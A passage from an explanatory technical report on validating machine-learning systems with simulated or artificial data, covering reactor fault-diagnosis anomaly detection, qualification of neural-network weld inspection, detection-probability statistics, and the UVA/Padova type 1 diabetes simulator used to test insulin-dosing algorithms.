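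The engineers then need a threshold. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the share of familiar readings with d² above a value t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore flags one familiar reading in 1,000. A system that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so it would raise about 86 false alarms daily. Reducing this to one a year requires a threshold of about 34.5, but the detector would then miss milder anomalies that the lower threshold catches, such as power 1.5 standard deviations above average with temperature 0.5 below, which gives a d² of 20.

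These figures are idealised. Successive readings resemble one another, so false alarms come in bursts, and real readings stray far from their average more often than a normal distribution predicts. Engineers can require an alarm to persist for ten seconds before reporting it, which removes brief spikes but also delays every genuine warning by ten seconds. Even one false alarm a year may be too many. At that rate, if an unfamiliar condition arises once in ten years, about ten alarms in eleven will be false, and operators will learn to discount them.

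The choice of reference data matters as much as the threshold. A detector fitted only to the plant's archive would flag every accident as unfamiliar, including those the network was trained on, and so would disqualify the network when operators need it. The reference data must therefore include the simulated accidents as well. A single average over steady running and all accidents would be too broad to exclude much, so engineers can calculate the distance to each listed condition separately and use the smallest.

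If the simulator represents an accident badly, the real readings may lie far from all the simulated ones, and the detector will correctly raise an alarm. But the real readings may instead resemble those of a different simulated accident. The detector then raises no alarm, and the network gives a wrong diagnosis. No threshold can prevent this, because the simulated examples themselves are wrong.

### A protection system that does not depend on the network

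Reactors already have automatic protection systems that use much simpler rules. If the pressure or another reading passes a fixed limit, the system shuts the reactor down without identifying the cause. Engineers can list the system's possible failures and test each one. The three regulators want safety never to depend on a single element, and suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI so that unknown failures cannot cause harm. They add that AI may be the wrong choice for some tasks.

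For a diagnostic network, this means a coverage gap could produce bad advice but should not prevent a shutdown. The RegLab participants also proposed requiring fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the network's output. For example, if the network reports a broken steam generator tube, a rule could require a radiation reading from the steam before the diagnosis reaches the operators. The rule would need a fallback in case the radiation monitor has failed.

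The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. If the network misses one accident in ten and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, independent failures would coincide once in 100,000 demands. Two systems that read the same faulty pressure gauge can fail together much more often. Separate sensors remove this shared dependence, but installing the same network at many plants creates another, because a single gap in its training data would affect all of them. The regulators call this risk common-cause failure.

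Engineers use physics codes to calculate the protection limits, and developers may use the same codes to generate training data. An error in how a code models boiling could therefore put a limit in the wrong place and also lead the network to learn the wrong pattern. Safety analysts add margins to the limits to allow for such errors, but a network has no such margin unless its developers deliberately vary the physics in its training data.

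Automatic shutdown also does not prevent every harmful action. After a tube breaks, operators have to close off the damaged steam generator and cool the reactor with the others. If the network identifies the wrong steam generator and operators trust the diagnosis, they may close off a healthy one while the damaged one keeps leaking. The reactor will already have shut down, so the remaining safeguard is an operator who checks the diagnosis against the instruments.

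## Artificial defects for training weld inspection

Operators of nuclear plants try to find cracks in pipes before the pipes break. Many cracks start at welds, where the joined pieces may be slightly misaligned and the metal stays under tension after cooling. A network could help find these cracks, but its developers, like those of networks that diagnose pipe breaks, lack real examples. They can safely make cracks on purpose, an option that reactor engineers lack.

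### What an inspector looks at

Inspectors examine welds using non-destructive testing, which leaves the welds undamaged. In an X-ray image, or radiograph, a gas pore shows up because it lets more radiation through than solid steel. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends pulses of sound into the metal and records the echoes. Side by side, the recordings from successive probe positions form an image in which a crack appears as a patch of strong echoes.

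The grain of the metal also scatters sound, especially in welds of austenitic stainless steel, a common material for nuclear pipework. Simple automatic systems raise an alarm when an echo exceeds a fixed strength. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) notes that human inspectors do far better than these systems in demanding cases because they also judge the pattern of the echoes.

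Weld inspection produces many images, but few of them show defects. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) reports that rules for storage tanks require radiographs of between 1% and 100% of the welds, depending on factors such as the thickness of the steel. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) encountered the shortage of defect examples in a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone seeks approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) attributes the shortage to high-quality manufacturing.

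One proposal in the sandbox, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, used two networks. The first would sort radiographs into cleared and defective, and the second would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every radiograph with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the cleared ones. If that sample were 5%, radiographers would not see 19 out of 20 defects that the networks missed.

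The developers train and test these models only on images that contain defects. A network can learn something about sound metal from the area around each defect. But testing only on these images cannot measure how often the system would reject an entirely sound weld, and most of the welds it inspects in service will be sound.

### Cracks grown in test blocks

The most realistic artificial defects are cracks grown in real steel. A manufacturer can repeatedly heat and cool a small area of a test block until the metal cracks from fatigue. Inspectors then scan the block with the same equipment they use on the plant, so the metal, the crack, the echoes and the noise are all real. Training on these scans assumes that a crack grown in a workshop resembles one that develops over years of service, but the two may differ. A corrosion crack, for example, may branch and return weaker echoes than a fatigue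 crack of the same depth.

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which nuclear plant operators lead, says in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) that realistic test pieces are expensive and slow to make, and usually replicate only a small fraction of the flaws that could occur. Engineers may also have to cut a test piece open to confirm the size of its cracks, which makes it unusable for further scans.

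With so few blocks, a network can learn to recognise the block instead of the crack. Suppose all the cracked blocks came from one batch of steel and all the clean ones from another. The network could then tell them apart by grain noise alone and get a perfect score on these blocks without detecting any cracks.

### Recorded echoes moved to new places

Virkkunen and colleagues made many training examples from a few real cracks by copying the cracks' echoes. Their software compares a scan of a cracked sample point by point with a crack-free area and extracts the difference as the crack's signal. It then inserts this signal into other parts of the scan, and can weaken it to imitate a smaller crack. The inspection industry calls the result a virtual flaw, and had already used virtual flaws to train people.

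The team used one weld in a stainless steel pipe, with three fatigue cracks 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. They generated 20,000 images for training and tuning from a single scan at the angle that showed the cracks best. They then made 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, and gave them to the network and to three experienced inspectors. They compared the results by the crack size above which each finds at least 90% of cracks, with 95% confidence, so a smaller size is better.

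The network found all 86 cracks and raised no false alarms. The crack sizes given for the inspectors were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, and the inspector with the 5.6 mm result made only two false calls. The researchers gave 0.9 mm for the network, the smallest crack it found, because the usual calculation does not work without any misses. To make the calculation work at all, they added 30 imaginary misses of zero-size cracks to everyone's results.

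Virkkunen and colleagues describe this as superhuman performance, but the network's lead depends on which inspectors it is compared with. In an earlier study with images from the same three cracks, eight inspectors on an advanced course read 150 images each. Most achieved between 1 and 2.5 mm, and the best achieved 1 mm, close to the network's 0.9 mm, with fewer than 20 false calls. This comparison is also rough, because the image sets differed.

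The more serious limitation is that the researchers trained the network on thousands of variations of three cracks, then tested it only on versions of the same three. They acknowledge that three cracks are clearly too few to capture natural variation, and they do not expect the network to work unchanged as a general crack detector. The company that made the cracks also supplied the virtual-flaw technique and the initial network, which is another reason to repeat the study independently.

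This method artificially combines real echoes with a real background. It assumes that a crack would return much the same echo in its new location, and that a small crack's echo looks like a faint copy of a large one's. The second assumption is doubtful, because echoes from the two ends of a crack arrive closer together when the crack is shallower, and weakening a signal does not change their timing.

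If the software leaves a faint seam around each pasted crack, a network could also learn to detect the seam instead of the crack, because the seam predicts the right answer perfectly. Virkkunen and colleagues guarded against this by copying crack-free sections to new places in the same way, so that any seam would also appear in clean images. Any test of a network trained on inserted defects should include this control.

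### Signals from a simulator

A simulator can produce defects that nobody has made or recorded. For ultrasound, it calculates how a pulse travels through the steel and reflects off a crack of any chosen shape. The calculation uses the laws of physics and the measured properties of the steel and probe, but the developer has to assume the grain structure, the roughness of the crack and the contact between probe and surface. If the simulated cracks all have smooth faces, they produce sharp echoes, and a network trained on them may miss a rough crack that scatters the sound.

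Recent work therefore tends to combine simulated data with measurements. *Machine Learning-Based Ultrasonic Weld Characterization Using Hierarchical Wave Modeling* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, to make simulated and real signals more alike. This step could smooth away a faint crack echo along with the differences it is meant to remove.

Another approach is to train a network on simulated signals first and then adjust it on a few real ones. *A Multi-Fidelity Convolutional Autoencoder-Transfer Learning Framework for Guided-Wave-Based Damage Diagnosis* (2026) tested this with ultrasonic waves that travel along a structure, though not for weld inspection. A network trained on many simulated signals and then on 168 measured ones was more accurate on 24 measured test signals than a network trained on the 168 alone. This is evidence that simulation can supplement a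 small real data set, but not that it could replace one, and 24 test signals are too few to establish high reliability.

Simulation can also supply test images instead of training data. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), a program generated X-ray images of weld flaws, varying their size, shape, location and angle to the beam, as well as the thickness of the surrounding metal. People then judged the images under controlled conditions. The results include real human error, which a fully simulated study would have to assume, but they still depend on how realistic the images are.

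### Arguing for the worst credible defect

The builder of an inspection system must show that it finds defects reliably. In ENIQ's process, the plant operator first specifies the component, the defects to find and the required performance. An independent panel, called the qualification body, then assesses a technical justification and practical trials on test pieces. The technical justification is a written argument that draws on physics, models, laboratory results and field experience. The trials may be open, meaning that the inspectors know where the defects are, or blind.

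ENIQ concedes that a purely statistical demonstration is often impractical because it would need too many defects. Engineers instead reason beforehand about which credible defects are hardest to find, and include these in the trials. For example, five crack sizes, five tilts, four positions and three degrees of roughness make 300 combinations. If physics shows that the smallest, most tilted, most distant and roughest crack returns the weakest echo, an inspection that finds it reliably should also find the other 299.

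This kind of coverage needs much less data than filling every combination, but it assumes that difficulty increases steadily in a known direction. That assumption is reasonable for a threshold on echo strength. It may not hold for a neural network, which may find a faint crack of a familiar shape but miss a large one whose shape was absent from its training data. Because the large crack's echo is strong, physical reasoning would not identify it as the worst case.

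Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, describe the usual outcome of the process as a statement of whether there is high confidence that the inspection will achieve the required capability in practice, rather than a number.

### Finding 29 out of 29

Where engineers do want a number, they measure the probability of detection (POD) as a function of defect size. They give inspectors cracks of many sizes, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve such as

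POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + (a₅₀ ÷ a)ᵏ),

where a is the crack size, a₅₀ is the size at which inspectors find half of the cracks, and k sets the steepness. With a₅₀ = 1 mm and k = 3.17, they would find 10% of cracks at 0.5 mm, 90% at 2 mm and 97% at 3 mm. A trial with few cracks leaves the curve uncertain. Engineers therefore use its pessimistic edge, so the size they can claim with 95% confidence would be larger than 2 mm.

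The radiograph proposal in ONR's sandbox has a target of this kind: at least 90% detection of actionable defects at 95% confidence, which ONR gives as the current industry standard. For defects of one size, the smallest trial that can demonstrate this follows from the rule for a run without failures. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of finding all of n independent defects would be 0.9ⁿ:

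0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

Twenty-nine is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%, so an inspection that finds all 29 defects meets the target. If it missed one, it would have to find 45 out of 46.

Even an inspection with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 defects, so it would fail the test about three times in four. Passing shows little more than that the inspection meets the target rate. Demonstrating 99% detection in the same way would require finding all of 299 defects.

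### Why copies of a crack are not independent trials

Multiplying 0.9 by itself 29 times assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from all the defects that could occur, so the calculation does not apply to copies of one crack. Suppose a network recognises 70% of the kinds of crack that occur and always misses the rest. It would find all of 29 different, randomly chosen cracks in about one test in 31,000, but it would find all of 29 near-identical copies of one randomly chosen crack in 70% of tests, because it would either recognise every copy or miss every copy.

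The same reasoning applies to the Virkkunen experiment, in which the network found the cracks in all 86 images. If the images were independent, this result would demonstrate a detection rate of at least 96.6% at 95% confidence. But the images came from three original cracks. If each image merely repeated the result for its original crack, the network in effect found three out of three, and the lower bound falls to 37% at the same confidence.

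The truth lies somewhere between, because a new background does make an image a partly new test. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of images, m is the number per original crack and ρ is the correlation between results for the same crack. With 86 images and about 29 per crack, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the equivalent number to 23, already too few for the 90% claim. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to six. Because the network found everything, its results cannot reveal which figure is right.

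Virkkunen and colleagues cite a US testing standard that requires 30 cracks, chiefly to capture the variation among them. To account for repetition, the 2026 radiography study separately models the variation between flaws, between inspectors, and between repeated readings by the same inspector. Showing a network the same image twice adds no information, because a network normally gives the same answer both times once its training has ended.

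Copies are still useful for training, and for testing how a network performs on different backgrounds. If developers report both the number of images and the number of original defects, an assessor can judge how strong the test evidence is.

### ENIQ's advice for systems that learn

In June 2021, ENIQ adapted its process to networks that analyse inspection data. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) considers uses ranging from a check on a human's finished analysis to full autonomy, and concludes that all of them need qualification. Even a network used only for a second opinion can influence the inspector. The radiograph proposal is near the autonomous end, because it relies on the networks alone for the areas that no person examines.

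The training data should cover the specified inspection target, include representative examples of both flaws and clean areas, and have no bias that could harm the results. ENIQ expects real data to be scarce and allows inserted and simulated defects if developers disclose them. Developers can support the use of these defects with physical reasoning and with studies that vary one property at a time. ENIQ sets no minimum quantity of data, but it suggests that developers show how performance changes as they add labelled examples. This is similar to the extrapolation the National Academies propose.

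The software must stop learning before qualification. A vendor can let a second copy keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors may not use its results until a new version has qualified. The qualification body keeps its own data set, which it uses only for qualification and never gives to the developers.

ENIQ normally separates open trials of the procedure from blind trials of the people. For a neural network it recommends a single blind trial, because the software does most of what a person would have done. The trial can include flaws smaller than the target size, to show the system's margin. ENIQ also widens the definition of a worst-case defect to include types that were rare in the training data. This covers a large crack of an unfamiliar shape, but only if the developers know which types are rare.

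ENIQ recommends monitoring the rate of false calls after qualification as an early warning, since an inspection offers far more opportunities for false calls than for missed defects. Suppose a system examines 10,000 defect-free images a month and wrongly flags 50. If that doubles to 100, the operator will notice within weeks. The same month might include only two real defects, and the system could miss one without anyone finding out.

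The warning does not work for every fault. If the probe makes poor contact, all the echoes weaken, and false calls may fall while missed cracks increase. An unexplained fall in false calls is therefore worth investigating as carefully as a rise.

*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its authors met consider ENIQ's framework flexible enough for machine learning. The paper also calls sophisticated data augmentation, such as copying defect signals, the key enabling technology, a view based partly on the authors' own experiments.

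### Moving a trained system to a new use

Echoes arrive later in a thicker pipe, and grain noise changes with the type of steel. A network trained on one type of weld and reused on another may therefore mistake normal noise for a crack, or a crack for normal noise.

The UK regulators first considered this in 2023, in a trial sandbox that included AI for checking the integrity of plant structures. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* advises anyone transferring a system to a new operation to assume that its existing training data are no longer adequate, "unless demonstrated otherwise".

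In the 2026 report, ONR expects that general learning from one application could speed up the next, although the system would need a new assessment and validation. "General learning" seems to mean what developers and regulators learned about building and assuring the system, not permission to rely on the same trained network. On that reading, the two reports agree, although the 2026 report sounds more permissive. ONR adds that less of this learning may carry over if people rely more on the AI in the new application. Neither report is a formal regulatory position.

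Validating the system again is expensive if it means making another 29 cracks. Virtual flaws are cheaper, because the software can move a recorded crack signal into a scan of the new component. This would test the network against the new background noise, but not against the kinds of crack the new component might develop. ENIQ sometimes permits qualification without new trials, if a system has already worked in similar settings and the developers can show that the data it receives have not changed. That would be hard to show if the steel or wall thickness were different.

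Smaller changes also need to be assessed. ENIQ lets a certificate for an inspection procedure remain valid indefinitely, but only within its defined limits and while the procedure, the equipment and any mandatory code stay the same. The qualification body has to assess every technical change. ONR considers full revalidation unnecessary for some changes, but it wants developers to assess the impact of each change first. That can be difficult for a network. Participants in the 2023 pilot warned that new data with a different noise level can have a large effect on performance.

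The pilot's participants saw no way to attach a reliability figure to an AI component, and neither did the Canadian, British and American regulators a year later. Where failure would have serious consequences, the pilot report advises designers to assume that the component fails every time. The 90% target in the 2026 proposal is compatible with this advice if it describes performance in a trial on specified defects, not the failure rate in service. The inspection is one of several independent layers of protection in the proposal, so a missed defect should not cause a leak by itself.

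## A diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal trials

Developers of insulin-dosing algorithms do much of their testing on simulated patients because doctors can't give hundreds of people dangerous overdoses of insulin to collect data. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood, so people with the disease have to inject it or use a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages nerves and blood vessels over the years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours and occasionally kills.

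An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The main difficulty is delay, because insulin takes time to pass from the skin into the blood and then works for hours. The algorithm can't take back a dose once the pump has delivered it.

The universities of Virginia and Padua built the UVA/Padova simulator to test insulin-dosing algorithms. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted it in place of animal trials. Its developers have since published much of what the early versions left out.

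### A body made of containers and flows

Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe models of the patient, the sensor and the pump, which the developer connects to the algorithm under test. ("In silico" means in a computer simulation.) The patient model treats the body as a few containers with glucose and insulin flowing between them. For the glucose in the blood, it calculates

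change = liver output + glucose from food − use by brain and red blood cells − loss through kidneys − net flow into other tissues.

Each flow has its own equation. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove it only above a threshold. The liver releases less glucose when glucose or insulin is high, while muscle and fat absorb more when insulin is high. Food passes through two stages in the stomach and one in the gut, and the stomach empties at a rate that depends on how full it is. The most important of the model's 26 adjustable parameters are the patient's insulin sensitivities, which set how strongly insulin reduces the liver's glucose release and how strongly it increases absorption by muscle and fat.

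The sensor model adds a delay, because real sensors measure the fluid between cells instead of the blood, and then adds errors. Kovatchev and colleagues compared these errors with data from 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 8.7% of the real errors and 8.6% of the simulated ones exceeded 20 mg/dl (milligrams per decilitre). This comparison covers how often errors of each size occur but not their order. A sensor that reads 25 mg/dl too high for three hours is more dangerous than one with the same errors scattered over a week, because the algorithm will keep adding insulin. The simulator links successive errors, but the comparison doesn't test whether it does so realistically.

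### Where the virtual patients came from

A virtual patient is one set of values for the parameters. The 2008 version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew each patient's values at random from a joint distribution, which describes how the parameters vary and which tend to vary together.

Kovatchev and colleagues describe the result as spanning the variability seen in people with type 1 diabetes. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), reliable joint distributions existed in 2008 only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that people with type 1 diabetes vary by the same amount and in the same pattern as those adults, then shifted the averages, for instance by raising the liver's output. The virtual children therefore have the spread of healthy adults, with a higher average insulin sensitivity.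 For adolescents, the developers lowered that average.

The developers checked the virtual population against clinical data. They compared how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in virtual and real patients, and they reproduced glucose curves from a study of children and from adults in whom doctors had deliberately caused moderately low glucose. These checks suggest that the population is realistic overall, but they can't confirm that it includes the unusual patients for whom an algorithm is most likely to fail.

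The 2013 version discards implausible virtual patients. One of its rules removes the roughly 5% with the most unusual combinations of values, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. This keeps impossible patients out of the simulator, but it may also exclude realistic patients with rare physiology. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of people with type 1 diabetes in 2025 at 9.5 million. If they followed the simulator's distribution exactly, the rule would leave out about 475,000 of them.

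The size of the virtual population also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. If an algorithm keeps all 100 virtual adults safe, it could still fail up to 3% of patients from the same distribution, at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

### What the acceptance covered

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing, the stage before an algorithm's first use in people. In April, it permitted a clinical trial of an artificial pancreas based solely on simulated tests.

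Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulated population reflects the differences between patients better than a small group of animals. They also value the simulator for tests that nobody could perform on a person. In one, a faulty pump empties its 300-unit reservoir at its maximum rate, delivering more than six days' supply of insulin for the average virtual adult. The glucose of a very insulin-sensitive virtual patient falls from 110 mg/dl to 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes, while that of a patient with low sensitivity takes more than two hours. An alarm would have to work within the shorter time. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes similar uses of a separate simulator from Cambridge University, including tests with lost sensor data, large calibration errors and unannounced meals.

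The simulator was a reasonable substitute for animal trials in this case because the next step after simulation was a supervised trial in people. Testing in an animal has the advantage of including bodily processes that nobody has modelled, but those processes may differ from a patient's.

FDA accepted the simulator only for a narrow purpose. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients, and they call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. They also thought it was premature to claim an FDA approval label. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, FDA accepted both the 2008 and the 2013 versions for a single meal only. Users can simulate several meals, but the developers warn that the results would not be realistic. The 2009 paper nevertheless illustrates the simulator with three identical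 days of three meals each.

### Low glucose in the first version

The most serious gap became apparent when people started using artificial pancreases. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that low glucose was much more frequent in recent trials than in the 2008 simulator. The virtual population had therefore made algorithms look safer than they were by understating the risk of low glucose, which can kill within hours.

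One cause was how the model treated insulin. In people with type 1 diabetes, insulin becomes more effective as glucose falls below a certain level, so a fall can accelerate. The 2013 version calculates the uptake of glucose by muscle and fat as

uptake = (V₀ + V × X × (1 + r × risk)) × G ÷ (K + G),

where G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the action of insulin above its normal level, and V₀, V, r and K are the patient's parameters. "Risk" is zero at the patient's normal glucose, rises as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60 mg/dl. If r × risk reaches 0.5, the extra insulin works half as strongly again. The 2008 equation did not include this term.

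The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that can reverse a drop in blood glucose by making the liver release more. In real patients the glucagon response weakens over years of diabetes, so the developers gave each virtual patient a duration of illness.

A third correction concerned the starting glucose level. The virtual patients in 2008 had an average normal level of about 140 mg/dl, while the target in the team's later trials was about 120. The virtual patients' glucose therefore had to fall by 70 mg/dl to reach the threshold for low glucose, compared with only 50 for real patients.

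The evidence for the new parts is weaker than the evidence for meals. To check the insulin term, the developers used data from 32 patients in whom doctors had steadily lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a simpler model containing the term to readings down to 60 mg/dl, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they had expected, because the simpler model had no glucagon, but many wrong models would also have predicted too low. For injected glucagon they had data from 11 adults, and they acknowledge that constantly changing insulin made glucagon's effect hard to isolate. Visentin and colleagues' title claims a match between the 2013 version and a clinical trial, which is stronger support because it concerns the whole simulator.

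### The same body all day

The early simulator also left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, a gap known from the start. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote in 2009 that sensitivity could vary in this way, but that nobody had measured the variation well enough to model it. According to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner in both early versions.

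An algorithm trained on a simulated body that never changes would have no examples from which to learn that the same insulin dose can have different effects at different times of day. For an adult who needs 50 units of insulin a day, one unit lowers glucose by about 34 mg/dl, according to a common rule of thumb that divides 1,700 by the daily total. The 2013 simulator also uses this rule. Suppose the algorithm learns that 6 units suit a certain meal and return this person's glucose to 120 mg/dl. If the person is 30% more sensitive to insulin at another time of day, the same dose acts like 7.8 units. The extra 1.8 units lower glucose by a further 61 mg/dl, to about 59, which is dangerously low.

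Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli noted that the simulator represented the patients in a clinical trial as a group, but that nobody had yet fitted the model to data from people with type 1 diabetes. They did so with 47 patients, each of whom ate dinner, breakfast and lunch during 23-hour visits. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) then published a version that varies insulin sensitivity within the day and reproduces the overnight rise in glucose that many patients have. They conclude that the simulator's domain of validity now extends from a single meal to a single day. That is the developers' own judgement, and a regulator would have to decide separately whether to accept the simulator for the wider use.

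A new version of the simulator also corrects a shortcoming only in the studies that use it. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation in sensitivity, and acknowledges that this limits its results for several meals. Developers who report testing an algorithm "on the UVA/Padova simulator" should therefore give the version number.

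### Exercise, illness and miscounted meals

Exercise lowers glucose and can increase insulin sensitivity for hours afterwards. Diabetes clinics routinely tell their patients this, so no clinical trial was needed to discover that the UVA/Padova simulator lacked physical activity. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* gives this omission as a reason for using another simulator, which Resalat and colleagues (2019) had built from the data of 20 real patients in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Their population has 99 virtual patients, but the evidence about how people respond to exercise still comes from 20, just as many copies of a few weld cracks still show only those few cracks. The validation used virtual twins of the same 20 patients, so it did not test the simulator on new people.

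The 2013 equations have no term for illness either. An infection can sharply raise a person's insulin needs for several days, and vomiting can remove a meal that the pump has already dosed for. Illness is harder to study than exercise because researchers can ask volunteers to cycle for an hour but can't ethically infect them to record their glucose curves. Routine recordings from pump users could supply some data if someone also recorded when the users were ill.

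The simulator's virtual population also lacks pregnant patients. The charity Breakthrough T1D describes a proposal to use data from pregnant patients to model how insulin sensitivity changes during pregnancy, and to add the model to the UVA/Padova simulator. Until such a version exists, results from the standard virtual adults are poor evidence for pregnant users.

Some missing conditions concern patient behaviour, such as forgetting doses, misjudging the carbohydrate in a meal and eating at irregular times. *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator* (Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2018) connects the body model to further modules to simulate treatment more realistically over several days. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino, 2020) adds variation in meal size and timing. These models describe typical behaviour, so a developer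 still has to add extreme cases, such as a patient who announces a large meal and then eats nothing.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Whether these gaps matter depends on the decision the simulation supports. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) states this principle for simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence. It draws on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, reports that FDA's earlier draft set out a nine-step framework.

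The assessment begins with the question of interest, which is the decision the manufacturer has to make. The manufacturer then defines the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question, and assesses model risk. Model risk combines influence, which is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with the other evidence, and consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Higher model risk requires stronger evidence that the simulation is credible. V&V 40 gives no formula for combining influence and consequence, so manufacturers usually grade each one and explain the result.

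The table applies these steps to a neural network that doses insulin. The grades are illustrative.

| | A clinical trial follows | The simulation stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the network safe enough for 15 adults to try for a day, with medical staff present? | Is a new network safe enough to release to 100,000 home users without a trial? |
| Influence | High, if there is no other preclinical evidence | High |
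| Consequence | Moderate, because staff can stop the pump and give glucose | Severe, because a user may be asleep and alone |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Evidence about the simulator | Agreement with real adults over a day, including at low glucose; realistic sensor and pump errors | The same over many days and for every group of users, plus exercise, illness and mistakes with meals |

The simulation has much the same high influence in both columns, because the 2008 trial went ahead on simulated evidence alone. The safeguard in that trial was the supervision of the participants. A developer seeking release without a trial could not supply all the evidence in the last row from the simulator versions described above, because they do not simulate exercise. The developer could reduce the simulation's influence by adding other evidence, such as a gradual release with close monitoring.

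A human trial that follows simulator testing also protects people more by limiting the harm from rare failures than by finding them. Suppose the network causes severe low blood sugar on one patient-night in 1,000, in a way the simulator can't reproduce. A trial of 15 people for one night each has a 1.5% chance of including such an event. Among 100,000 home users, it would happen about 100 times every night. So even if the trial finds no problems, the argument about rare events still depends heavily on the simulator.

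MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The guidance can help developers establish that the virtual patients used for a dosing network are credible, but they have to assess the network itself by other means. As with the reactor networks, testing on the simulator that supplied the training data can hide that simulator's errors, so developers should treat training and testing as separate contexts of use. European rules apply a comparable credibility assessment to vehicle simulators.

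### Networks that copy a tested algorithm

Researchers at the University of Virginia have taken a cautious route to learned dosing by training a neural network to imitate the output of an algorithm that real patients had already used. The original algorithm uses model predictive control, which means that it forecasts glucose for several possible doses and chooses the best. The researchers trained the network because these forecasts require a lot of computing for a small device. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the original algorithm.

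Veeva's registry entry *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes a trial in which 15 participants each used the neural network for 18 hours and the original algorithm in a separate period, in random order. Everyone knew which one was running. According to Trials.co, the participants were adults who already used a commercial artificial pancreas, and the sessions took place in a supervised hotel. Glucose stayed in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dl 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm, according to results published in 2024 and covered in Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study find* (2024).

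*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller network in a new system called AIDANET. Six adults spent seven days on their usual treatment and seven days on AIDANET during ordinary life. The network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Average glucose was 161 mg/dl with AIDANET and 168 with usual treatment, and participants spent 1.6% of the time below 70. Without announcing meals, they stayed in the target range 67.7% of the time. With only six people, the difference in averages could easily be due to chance, but the trial shows that the network can run for a week outside a hotel.

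The review also reports that 99% of the network's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and that there was no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. If the pump receives a command every five minutes, about three of its 288 daily commands would differ by more. Small differences can also accumulate. An excess of 0.0317 units in every command for two hours totals 0.76 units, which would lower glucose by about 26 mg/dl in the adult who needs 50 units a day. In practice the network would give less insulin as glucose fell, unless a sensor error concealed the fall.

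These results compare the network with the dosing algorithm it copies and don't measure how well virtual patients predicted real ones. As with the collision-avoidance networks that copy a table, an accurate copy keeps any mistakes in the original. The copy may also be inaccurate where training examples were sparse. If the examples came only from virtual patients who never exercise, the network could choose different doses from the original when a user goes running, even though the original had handled exercise in its own trials. Developers can check for this without giving anyone insulin by running both on recordings from real users and comparing the doses.

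### Controllers that learn from virtual patients alone

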